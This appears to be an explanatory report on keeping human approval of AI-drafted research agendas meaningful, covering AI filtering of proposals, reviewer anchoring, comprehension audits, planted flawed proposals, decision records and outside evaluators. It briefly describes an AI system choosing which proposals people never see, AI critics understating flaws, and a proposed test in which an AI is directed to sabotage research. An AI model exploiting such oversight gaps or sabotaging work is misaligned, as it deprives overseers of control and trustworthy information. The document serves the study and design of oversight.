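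*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) gives an idea of what such a filter loses. Six freely available models scored 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. If a funder used that model to discard half of 200 proposals, and the scores followed bell curves, it would discard about four of the 13 that reviewers would have ranked highest. A coin toss would discard six or seven. These were small models, and stronger ones may do better. The reviewers were also an unreliable standard, since individual reviewers' scores correlated with one another at only 0.24.

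A laboratory can cap its own AI system at 13 proposals a month without any protest, but if that system drafts all 200 proposals, the cap lets it choose which 187 nobody sees. A scientist who may submit only six applications also chooses among their own ideas, but the review panel still sees ideas from thousands of other people. The laboratory can keep a partial check on the AI system's choices by filling a few of the 13 places at random from the proposals the system left out.

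### Approving goals and budgets instead of projects

Approvers could instead decide what the research is for, how much money and computing power it may use, and when it must stop, and leave individual projects to the AI system. A laboratory head might approve the goal of finding a cheaper way to supervise strong models, a budget of 500 chips for three months, and a rule that the work ends if no method beats the current one within six weeks. The head then makes one careful decision instead of 200 hurried ones, and makes it before the AI system has filtered anything.

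Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon have proposed that grant panels move in the same direction, responding to AI-polished applications by putting more weight on teams and their research programmes. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, think this makes sense but warn that it can favor people who have already received funding. They cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants with nearly identical review scores. Over the next eight years, those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much later funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers applied less often. A laboratory that lets an AI system extend whatever has gone well so far could neglect new lines of work in the same way. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty they resolve.

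Even after people approve a goal, somebody still has to decide whether each project serves it. Almost any project serves a goal like "make our models more reliable", so a reviewer who checks projects against it will approve good and bad ones alike. A narrower goal is easier to check, but it rules out directions that nobody thought of when writing it. Stopping rules can also miss problems. In the Princeton-led test of open-ended research, the agents went wrong while well under budget, so a spending limit alone would not have caught the problem.

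Reviewers can check a sample of proposals. Suppose the eight reviewers spend 20 of their 80 monthly hours on goals and the other 60 on reading ten proposals, five from the 13 that the AI system chose to run and five from the 187 it dropped. If four of the 13 don't serve the goal, the five readings from that group have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only one doesn't, the chance is 38%. Only the readings from the dropped proposals can show what the system is leaving out.

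In simulations, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) found that when an AI workflow made fewer errors, experts had to evaluate fewer outputs before it could safely automate the same share of tasks. This result assumes that experts can mark each output right or wrong, which is seldom possible for a research project when it is approved.

Software can also give approvers an overview of an AI system's work. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, mapped 103 papers by FARS, a system that wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours of continuous running. Their tool shows how the topics shift over time and which weaknesses recur, such as poor comparisons with existing methods. However, the quality scores come from an AI reviewer that gave about three quarters of the papers between 5 and 6, so the scores are little help in choosing which papers to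 read. Pal and Mueller present a case study and did not test whether people make better decisions with the tool.

### People at three points in a study

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, come closest to testing this kind of arrangement in research. Their AI agents carried out studies on four health and population datasets, while people decided which question to pursue, whether the method could answer it, and whether to publish. People made the first two decisions before seeing the results. Experts who didn't know which system had produced each study found a critical failure in 16 of 100 studies from this system and in 72 of 100 from one that used the same AI model without these human decisions.

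Besides the difference in gates, the first system used fixed code to prepare the data and calculate results, while the second let the AI write that code. Zhu and colleagues separated the two changes in a smaller experiment.

| Studies with a critical failure | Human gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by AI | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In total, 13 of 40 studies failed with gates and 21 of 40 without, a gap that could still be due to chance. The scoring also favors gates, because Zhu and colleagues counted it as a success when a person refused to publish a flawed study. A gatekeeper who refused everything would have had a perfect record. They didn't measure how long people spent at the gates, and their description of the method mentions "approval agents" at the gates, so it is hard to tell how much judging the people did.

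In one of the studies, the system proposed to find out whether a Chinese health insurance scheme for rural residents reduced inflammation, by comparing insured villagers with city residents. The question was reasonable and passed the first gate. A statistical test then showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate its effect, and the person at the last gate refused to publish. Because a reasonable question can be approved before anyone knows whether the available data can answer it, a laboratory head who approves goals needs at least one later decision point, after the first evidence arrives and before most of the money is spent.

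### Judging before seeing the AI's view

Fewer and larger decisions don't protect approvers from being swayed by a recommendation. To address that, researchers have tried cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, usually by requiring them to commit to their own judgment first. In the 2021 experiments that Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in *To Trust or to Think*, forcing reduced overreliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes.

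Later evidence supports the idea that order matters. In a preregistered study, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) asked people to estimate quantities and showed them a misleading figure either before or after the background information. The figure influenced estimates less when people saw it last, but it still influenced them. On a scale where 0 means repeating the figure and 1 means being as far from it as the truth is, estimates averaged 0.51 when people saw the figure first and 0.68 when they saw it last.

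Experts respond similarly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. On average, they moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate, whether or not this improved their answer, and they seemed to move further under time pressure. A grant reviewer who scored a proposal 4 out of 10 and then moved halfway toward an AI's score of 8 would end up at 6, which might be enough to fund it.

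*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs also failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations there, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Scientists probably enjoy it more than most people do, but they may not when they are tired from a week of reviewing proposals.

Judging a proposal before seeing the AI's recommendation is harder when the AI also wrote the proposal, because there is no neutral version to read. A laboratory head could still write down, before opening the AI's plan, which three or four questions the group should pursue next year and what evidence would change that list. This might take half a day for a yearly agenda. It would be impractical for hundreds of small approvals, where the head could instead answer a short question about each plan or a sample of them.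 *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* develops two such questions for AI-written plans. The first is what the AI must have assumed in choosing a particular step. The second is which step is most critical and what would happen if it failed or changed.

How much harm the method does depends on how good the AI is. Berger and colleagues found that people who commit to an answer first often reject correct advice. If the AI usually chooses better than the approver, writing down an opinion first may make the approver stick to a mistake. But it also leaves a record, so the laboratory can later compare the approver's list and the AI's with what happened.

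### A second AI that argues against the proposal

An approver who reads only the case for a plan may not think of the case against it. A laboratory could have a second AI system write that case, which could also help an approver who knows the field less well. Anthropic's trial with data analysts had only one agent. A second agent arguing for the other option might have cancelled much of the first one's influence, or the analysts might have sided with whichever agent was more persuasive. No published experiment seems to have tested opposing AI systems on people who approve research agendas.

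Evidence about AI critics is mixed. In Zhu and colleagues' insurance study, the AI reviewers noticed the divergence between the groups but at first understated it and suggested ways to repair the analysis. They treated it as a reason not to publish only after repeated rounds. Much of the check on the analysis came from the fixed statistical test, which no argument could weaken.

Critics can also influence one another. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had AI judges score work from 0 to 5, sometimes with a score from an earlier round attached. The researchers presented the earlier score as genuine but had picked it at random from below the pass mark of 4. They conclude that such scores compromise the judge's independence. A laboratory should therefore not show the critic the first system's rating.

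Shared errors are a bigger risk, because critics trained on data similar to the proposer's may miss the same flaws. Suppose 20% of proposals are bad, and a critic that has to argue against every proposal makes a convincing case against 60% of the good ones. Out of every 100 proposals, the critic would then make a convincing case against 48 good ones.

| | Critic with its own view | Critic with the proposer's blind spots |
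|---|---|---|
| Convincing case against a bad proposal | 90% | 65% |
| Chance the proposal is bad after a convincing case | 27% | 21% |
| Chance the proposal is bad after a weak case | 6% | 18% |

A critic that shares the proposer's blind spots misleads approvers most when it makes a weak case against the proposal. An approver who thinks the critic is independent will be too reassured by the weak case and put the risk at 6% when it is really 18%. A critic from another company may help a little, but the ideas that different companies' models produce overlap a good deal. A critic with different information, such as the group's own failed experiments, might help more.

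The critic's argument also takes time to read, so an approver with 24 minutes would have 12 for each side. A laboratory could ask the critic for only its strongest objection and a fact that supports it. The approver can then check that fact without having to decide which system writes better.

### Making refusal as easy as approval

Even an approver with a sound objection may sign if refusing takes more work, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment, or if the fallback is bad. An institution can make refusing easier than approving by asking for a written reason to approve a plan and only a line to refuse one. It can improve the fallback by keeping a short queue of modest projects that staff have already chosen, so that refusing the AI's plan doesn't leave the computers idle.

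Approvers also need a way to say that they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice from an AI makes people less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. Adding an "undecided" box to the form may therefore do little on its own. It might help more if approvers filled it in before reading the recommendation, and if marking a plan undecided sent it back for a specific piece of evidence.

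Formal permission to refuse isn't enough if managers discourage refusals. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example from Poland in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. A junior scientist who has to refuse a plan that the laboratory director likes is in a similar position.

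When refusing is easy, a tired reviewer may turn away good projects simply because they are difficult. A laboratory also has to keep its queue of spare projects up to date, or refusing a project will mean running an outdated one instead.

### What European rules and guidance ask

Two European documents deal with human oversight of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard the output, and stop the system. The EDPS paper covers working conditions in more detail, but it is advice and doesn't interpret the law.

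| Change | Article 14 | EDPS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer decisions | No limit on volume | Enough time for each review |
| Goal-level approval | Not covered | Checking a sample, with the warning that harm may already have happened |
| Judging first | Awareness of automation bias | A judgment before the output appears, where time allows |
| Opposed advice | Two people must confirm a biometric identification | A second reviewer, who may work without seeing the first one's decision |
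| Easy refusal | Power to override, disregard or stop | No fear of consequences for overriding |

Both documents rely on a second person where a laboratory might use a second AI system. The EDPS also recommends that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organization treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. A laboratory whose staff accept nearly every AI-drafted plan would then openly declare that it has delegated these decisions, as described earlier, and adopt safeguards to match.

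Neither document covers research planning. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. An AI system that assigns researchers to projects based on their behavior or personal traits could still fall under the rules on managing workers. The EDPS paper concerns automated decisions about individuals, so it is more relevant to a funder that lets AI reject people's applications than to a laboratory choosing experiments. A laboratory could still adopt most of the advice, since little of it depends on who is affected.

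### Whether slower review forfeits discoveries

All of these changes slow decisions down, so a laboratory may lose discoveries while its proposals wait. The example of the invented group that can read 13 of 200 proposals shows when this happens. Suppose 160 of the proposals would each gain the laboratory one unit of value and the other 40 would each lose it one. The reviewers approve 95% of the beneficial proposals and 30% of the harmful ones, as Reviewer A did.

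If the laboratory had the resources to run all 200 projects, running them unread would gain 120, while reading 13 and rejecting the rest would gain about 9. The objection is right in this case, and insisting on human review of every project would lose most of that gain.

If the laboratory could afford only 13 projects, funding 13 at random would gain 7.8. If people instead read 13 proposals, funded those that passed and filled the two or three remaining places with unread proposals, the gain would be 10.5. Review loses few discoveries here, because the budget would have stopped 187 projects anyway. Even if reading delayed every project by a month and the results stayed useful for only 18 months, the gain would still be about 9.9. The ERC is in this position, with 373 grants for 7,710 applications.

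Many laboratories fall between these cases, with many cheap experiments and a few expensive ones. They could openly leave the cheap ones to the AI system and read only the proposals where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose a bad project among the 13 largest would lose the laboratory 5 instead of 1. Funding those 13 unread would lose 2.6, while reading them first would gain 6.0, an improvement of 8.6. Spending the same 78 hours on 13 ordinary proposals would improve the result by only 1.3. Reviewers can usually identify the largest projects from the budget line, without spending six hours reading each proposal, but a cheap project can also be dangerous.

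These figures assume that reviewers refuse unusual projects no more often than ordinary ones. If the 1 in 20 good projects they turn down tend to be unusual, the loss from review is larger than the averages. A laboratory could guard against this by reserving a place or two each month for proposals that one reviewer wants badly and the others would refuse.

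## Testing whether review is real

Even if a laboratory cuts the number of proposals and makes refusal easy, it may not know whether its approvers would stop a bad plan. To find out, it could question them about what they approved, plant flawed proposals among those they review, or study the records they leave. Nobody seems to have published results from any such test on people who approve AI-drafted agendas. The best available material is a detailed but untried design for questioning approvers and a 2009 undercover investigation of medical ethics boards.

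### Examining the people who approved the work

A comprehension audit is an independent oral exam that tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed the idea in October 2026, compare it to a thesis defense. Some industries already test people as well as products. Nuclear plant operators, for example, need a license. But scientists understand the principles of a reactor much better than those of an advanced AI system.

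Auditors working inside the laboratory would follow its research and select "contributions", such as a finished experiment or a new training method. They would pick some at random and others because they are important or show signs of little human attention. A contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it. The auditors would prepare without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting on too little notice for them to cram. If there is already strong evidence that those people understand the work, the auditors could skip the meeting and explain why in writing, unless they picked the contribution at random.

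The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. The staff may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyze the work or compose answers. They must say if an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. They restate each answer and follow up, because a first answer is easier to rehearse than a second. In an invented case from Bodkin and colleagues, a team describes its overall design well and fails only on a follow-up question.

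Auditors give the team a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, based on what it understood when it approved the work. For every important aspect of the work, at least one person in the room must be able to answer questions. A gap in a minor area earns a conditional pass with a deadline for closing it, and a single critical gap means a failure. Errors of scientific judgment don't count, so a team that thoroughly understands a poor idea passes.

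After a failure, the laboratory has to stop developing the work and hold back any release that depends on it, including internal ones, until the team has closed the gap. The hold continues during an appeal. It also applies if the meeting doesn't happen by the deadline, so a team can't avoid the hold by putting off the meeting. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw earlier releases. A failure must not affect anyone's performance review.

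### How many audits it takes

Suppose that a share p of the laboratory's work would fail an audit. A randomly chosen piece passes with probability 1 − p, and n pieces all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the probability that all 17 pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for other cases.

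| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A laboratory can pass all 17 audits even if some of its work would fail. If 5% of the work would fail, the chance of passing them all is 42%, and 17 passes are compatible with a failure share as high as 16%. The formula also assumes that auditors recognize every failure they examine. If they miss four in ten, a laboratory where a quarter of the work would fail needs 29 audits instead of 17.

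No laboratory has tried the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. They propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit. Two auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. They concede that if the pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well or the audits might be unable to detect ignorance. A laboratory could help tell which by having a few volunteers defend work they had no part in. If the auditors passed these volunteers, their other passes would be little evidence that staff understood their work.

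### Examining a plan before anyone carries it out

These audits examine completed research, where the auditor can inspect code, results and a history of changes. Someone who has just approved an agenda has none of these to explain. An audit of the approval would have to examine the choice itself, after the signature and before most of the spending. The earlier example of a laboratory head who approves 500 chips for three months to find a cheaper way to supervise strong models is one such approval.

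| Question | A reassuring answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What else could have used the chips? | Includes a project that the AI-drafted plan left out | Lists only the plan's own runners-up |
| Why did you refuse those projects? | Gives a reason for each, and says what would reverse it | Repeats the plan's rationale |
| What result would end this project? | No method beats the current one by week six | "If it clearly isn't working" |

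Fluent answers from the approver aren't enough, because most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial justified their choices with the agent's own arguments. The auditor can get past this by changing a fact and asking whether the order of projects would stay the same, for example with half the chips or if a rival group published the main result next month. The plan doesn't contain the answer, so the approver has to work it out. The auditor also has to research the alternatives independently, since the plan lists only the ones the AI system kept.

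The auditor can file the approver's answer about stopping the project and check it in week six. If no method has beaten the current one by then and the project is still running, the approver should be able to say what changed.

Sampling doesn't work for a yearly agenda, because there is only one to sample. A laboratory would have to audit every agenda and sample only the hundreds of smaller approvals that follow. An approver could also answer all three questions well but still sign whatever arrives, because the audit tests whether they can judge an agenda and provides little evidence of whether they ever refuse one.

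### Planting flawed proposals

A laboratory can test its reviewers by planting a proposal with a known flaw among the real ones and seeing whether they catch it. This helps because nobody can be sure which real proposals reviewers should have refused.

Suppose a laboratory plants ten flawed proposals and its reviewers approve nine. The best estimate of their approval rate for such proposals is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. Ten planted proposals are therefore too few to distinguish reviewers who miss just over half of the flaws from reviewers who miss nearly all of them. The result is still enough to rule out a good reviewer, since Reviewer A from the earlier example, who approves 30% of bad proposals, would approve nine or more of ten in only about one in 7,000 such tests. If the laboratory planted 40 and reviewers approved 36, the interval would narrow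 to between 76% and 97%.

Planted test items use up the reading time they are meant to test. At six hours each, ten of them would take 60 of the 80 hours that the eight reviewers together have in a month. Planting one a month would use only six of those hours, but getting a result would take most of a year.

Reviewers can pass the test by rejecting everything, so a laboratory also needs to know how they treat sound work. One way is to copy a real proposal that looks sound, add a single flaw to the copy, such as pilot data that contradict the main claim, and send the two versions to different reviewers. If reviewers approve both versions equally often, the flaw made no difference to their decisions. When an AI system filters proposals before people see them, the laboratory has to add flawed proposals after that step to test the reviewers, because adding them earlier tests the filter.

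The clearest precedent comes from medicine. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve many experiments on people before they begin. Medical Device Daily reported that Congressman Bart Stupak, whose committee was investigating these boards, wanted to know whether they were "rubber stamping research studies". Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, invented a company and a device to help women heal after surgery. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how they sent three commercial boards a plan to test the device on patients.

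Two boards replied with so many questions that the investigators, who had no medical expertise, gave up. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. The other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and one of its members later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, Coast IRB, approved the plan by seven votes to none. In its minutes, Coast described the device as "probably very safe" and accepted the company's false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it. A search of the agency's database would have contradicted that claim.

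The votes alone prove little because each board received only one planted proposal, and Reviewer A would also approve a single bad proposal 30% of the time. The minutes are stronger evidence because they show that the board saw no need for a risk assessment. The investigators also chose boards with light initial paperwork, so the result can't show how common such approvals were.

Coast also had grounds for complaint. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the investigators forged a Virginia medical license after Coast asked for proof that the lead researcher had one, so the test measured resistance to fraud as well as scientific judgment. None of the three boards questioned the forged license, but two still found the flaws in the science. A laboratory that plants proposals should use genuine credentials and put the flaw in the reasoning.

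Coast IRB oversaw about 300 active studies by some 3,000 investigators, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter*. Soon after the GAO investigation, it decided to shut down and hand its trials to other boards (CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*). If reviewers of research agendas expected similar consequences, they would refuse every proposal that looked odd. When a reviewer misses a planted proposal, a laboratory will learn more if it examines the workload before it questions the reviewer.

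Managers can game planted proposals too, by giving them flaws that nobody could miss. Reviewers who spot a plant can warn their colleagues, and one written by a person may stand out among AI-drafted proposals. Someone outside the review group should choose the flaws, have the usual AI system write the text, and withdraw any plant that is approved before anyone spends money on it. Chan and colleagues have proposed a similar exercise in which an organization directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its oversight would catch the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated oversight, so it would not replace plants that test human reviewers.

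### Records of what people refused

An auditor needs evidence from the time of the choice to learn why somebody chose one project over another. Memory is a poor substitute, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial showed when they left the agent out of their explanations. Trattner observes in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, December 2026) that journals ask researchers to disclose that they used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices, including what to study.

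Published papers contain little of this information. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* reports a review of 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of its suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. Some older systems kept better records. Ding and colleagues note that the "Robot Scientist" program, which automated yeast genetics experiments two decades ago, logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form.

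The rejected options are the most useful part of such a record. A good writer can justify almost any approved plan, but an auditor who has the rejected options can rerun the decision. Suppose an approver chose the AI system's top-ranked option in 48 of 50 decisions, each with five options. The system may simply rank well. To check, the auditor can give colleagues the same options, shuffled and without the ranking. If they pick the top-ranked option 45 times, the merits of those options probably explain the approver's choices. If they pick it 15 times, when guessing would produce ten, the approver was probably relying heavily on the ranking, unless the approver knew something the colleagues didn't. An auditor can also use the record to check later whether another group succeeded with a rejected idea.

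Recording everything would be impractical. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) proposes that, in automated experiments, AI-controlled instruments log their goal, the evidence, the candidate actions, the action they took and any human override. People would explain only consequential choices, such as why they began a program or stopped an experiment. This division is sensible because a fixed script can take thousands of measurements without a new decision, while one decision can redirect a whole project.

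Records have to be written before the results exist, or the people or systems writing them can change their account to fit. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI system that chooses its own research questions must record its reasons for choosing a topic before it runs the experiments, in files that it can add to but not rewrite. The prototype in *TRACE* (2026) records what people asked an agent to do, what it chose, what somebody checked and who accepted the result. Work that nobody has accepted stays visibly unaccepted, even when agents produce it faster than people can approve it. The developers don't promise that this will improve the research.

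An approver can make this a formality by letting the AI system fill in the record. The system could list three weak alternatives beside the plan it recommends, and the approver could sign the list unread. Shuffling the options wouldn't reveal this, because colleagues would reject the weak ones too. The auditor would have to check whether approvers ever choose an alternative from these lists, and what the system discarded before it wrote them.

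The other objection is the time required. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even a modest writing project can involve hundreds of prompts, and that putting them in order may take many hours. Some otherwise honest researchers would avoid that work by not mentioning the AI. Writing a few lines about each major decision would take far less time than compiling complete transcripts, though people will neglect even that if nobody reads what they write.

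### What routine figures can tell an auditor

Laboratories can collect some figures without running any special test, such as the time reviewers spend, the changes they request and the proposals they refuse. None of these figures proves that review is real. A long review time, for example, may only mean that the reviewer left the document open over lunch. Very short times are more informative. Some ethics boards spent one or two minutes on each review, according to an earlier report cited by GAO, and nobody can study a research plan in that time.

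Requested changes can be trivial. Coast made the invented company rewrite its patient consent form at a fifth-grade reading level, which would have counted as scrutiny in a tally of changes. The other two boards asked for evidence that could have changed their decision. An auditor has to read the requests to see this difference, and has to read the refusals too, because their number doesn't show whether reviewers refused the right proposals.

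Figures such as refusal rates and review times become less informative once they are targets. Under a quota of 10% refusals, reviewers will refuse whichever proposals have the least support, and under a 30-minute minimum they will leave proposals open until the time is up. Even without a target, a figure can stay level while reviewers' attention drops, as seems to have happened with the review rate for open-source code.

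The figures are still useful for deciding where to look. Bodkin and colleagues suggest adding measures from staff exchanges with agents, such as how precisely people specify the work, how often they probe or redirect an agent, and how long they inspect its output. If auditors can use warning signs to find a group in which 25% of the work would fail instead of 5%, they need 17 audits instead of 90 for a 99% chance of finding a failure. But audits chosen this way can't show how common failures are across the laboratory, and staff may learn to avoid the warning signs, so some audits should remain random.

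### When the audit is a formality

Auditors can become rubber stamps for the same reasons as approvers, and they may also depend on the people they examine. To get US health department money for experiments on people, researchers need an "assurance", an approved declaration that they will follow the rules. In the ethics-board investigation, the department granted one to the invented company, which had named as its ethics board a second invented organization whose only address was a mailbox.

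Three employees handled about 600 filings a month, or roughly ten per person per working day. Department officials told GAO the process was not a meaningful protection against such manipulation. Yet staff at one of the boards that rejected the plan said the assurance number the company had obtained through this process, and posted on its website, had made it look credible.

AI companies already hold certificates that could mislead people in a similar way. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Auditors verify that management processes exist, and the standard doesn't cover whether staff understand the work.

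Several parts of the comprehension audit are meant to guard against lenient auditors. Auditors rotate between teams, and a review board watches for those who lean too heavily on AI or dismiss too many cases without a meeting. The strongest protection would be mandatory audits by an outsider the laboratory can't choose. At present there are only a few leading laboratories and they take part voluntarily, so an evaluator that offends one risks losing much of its access. Planted proposals also help because the right answer is known before anyone gives an opinion, which makes it harder for a friendly auditor to be generous.

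Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reports the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently but have to accept redactions of confidential information.

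Access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the findings. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The resulting report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't public, a broader right than the one in its October announcement, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

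Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company's arrangement tests whether staff understand the research they approve. METR's project measured how fast the work was going, not whether staff understood it, but it had access to internal data and to employees willing to talk, which is most of what a comprehension audit needs. At the rate planned for the pilot, 17 audits would take auditors about 770 hours, or a little over three weeks for a team of six.
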